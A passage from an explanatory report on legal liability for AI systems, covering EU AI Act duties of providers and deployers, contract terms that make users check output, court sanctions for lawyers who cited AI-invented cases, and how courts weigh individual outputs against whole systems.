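| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before use | Manage risks, check the training data, test and document the system, write instructions | Appoint trained people with the authority to oversee it; public bodies also assess its effect on people's rights |
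| During use | Monitor how the system performs | Follow the instructions, use suitable input data where it controls them, keep logs for at least six months |
| After a problem | Correct, disable or withdraw the system and report serious incidents | Stop using it if it poses a risk and inform the provider |

Even if the provider meets the accuracy requirement in Article 15, the deployer still has its own duties. The office would breach them if it used the classifier for a benefit that the instructions don't cover. If it substantially modified the classifier, it could become a provider and take on a provider's duties too.

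The EU has delayed these duties, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that it left those on risk management, data and human oversight unchanged. Providers of general-purpose models already have separate duties. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains that on 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them.

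The EU's AI Act doesn't itself entitle an injured person to damages. But a breach of the Act can help their claim under the Product Liability Directive, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that the product is defective. One example in the directive is a product without the logging functions required by law, so missing logs could count against the manufacturer.

### Terms that tell the user to check

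Providers' contracts often make users responsible for checking output. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, quotes OpenAI's terms, which state that output may be inaccurate and that users should not rely on it as their only source of truth. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear the losses from an AI agent.

How much such terms protect a company depends on the claim. Warnings helped OpenAI against Walters because they affected what a reader would believe. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but never gave the tribunal a copy. Under the Product Liability Directive, a contract can't limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person, but it can determine which of two companies eventually pays. The Directive doesn't cover lost money, so a clause like JPMorgan's may still determine who bears the loss, unless another law overrides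 the clause. The benefits claimant never agreed to the supplier's terms, so they can't take away her rights.

The duty to check AI output can stay with the user, and courts have penalized lawyers who cited invented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but the lawyers had stood by the fake decisions after the court questioned them. In May 2025, in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,100. He had found their brief persuasive until he looked up the cases. In September 2025, a California appeal court fined another lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. It refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly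 because that side hadn't noticed the fabrications.

By November 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions worldwide about material invented by AI, many of them involving people without a lawyer. Several more appeared each day. Even if a tool invents only 1 per cent of its citations, each independently of the others, a brief with 30 citations has a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one invented citation.

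The judges in these cases didn't need to know the tool's error rate. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists, so a lawyer who doesn't check has little excuse. A user can't check a classifier's flag or a medical prediction nearly as easily, so it would be unfair to hold that user to the same standard.

### This output, or the system?

The cases differ in how much attention the court paid to the particular output:

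| Case | What the decision mainly turned on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moffatt | Whether this answer was misleading | Air Canada pays |
| Munich ruling on AI Overviews | Whether the false claims were Google's own words | Google liable; it is challenging the ruling |
| Invented citations | Whether the cases exist and the lawyer checked | Fines |
| Walters | What a reader would believe, and how careful OpenAI was | OpenAI wins |
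| Tesla crash | The design and the warnings | Tesla pays a third of the compensation, plus punitive damages |
| Mobley | Whether the software disadvantages a group | Undecided |

Courts seem to focus on the output when an organisation presents it as its own statement and the right answer is easy to find. They seem to focus on the system when the claimant must prove fault, a defective design or a pattern across many people. This is a tentative reading of a few cases from different legal systems, and the legal rules partly explain the difference in focus. For example, a public figure suing over a false statement in the US must prove more than its falsity, whereas German courts can prohibit a false statement about someone without proof of carelessness.

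If the invented office sent a letter with the wrong appeal deadline, the error would resemble the answer that Moffatt received, and the system's good average accuracy would be a poor defence. Someone claiming that the classifier flags too many self-employed people would need error rates for that group. In a dispute over an individual debt, the court may not need to consider the system's performance. When the Federal Court of Australia ruled on Robodebt, it was enough that averaged income could not establish that the person owed the money.
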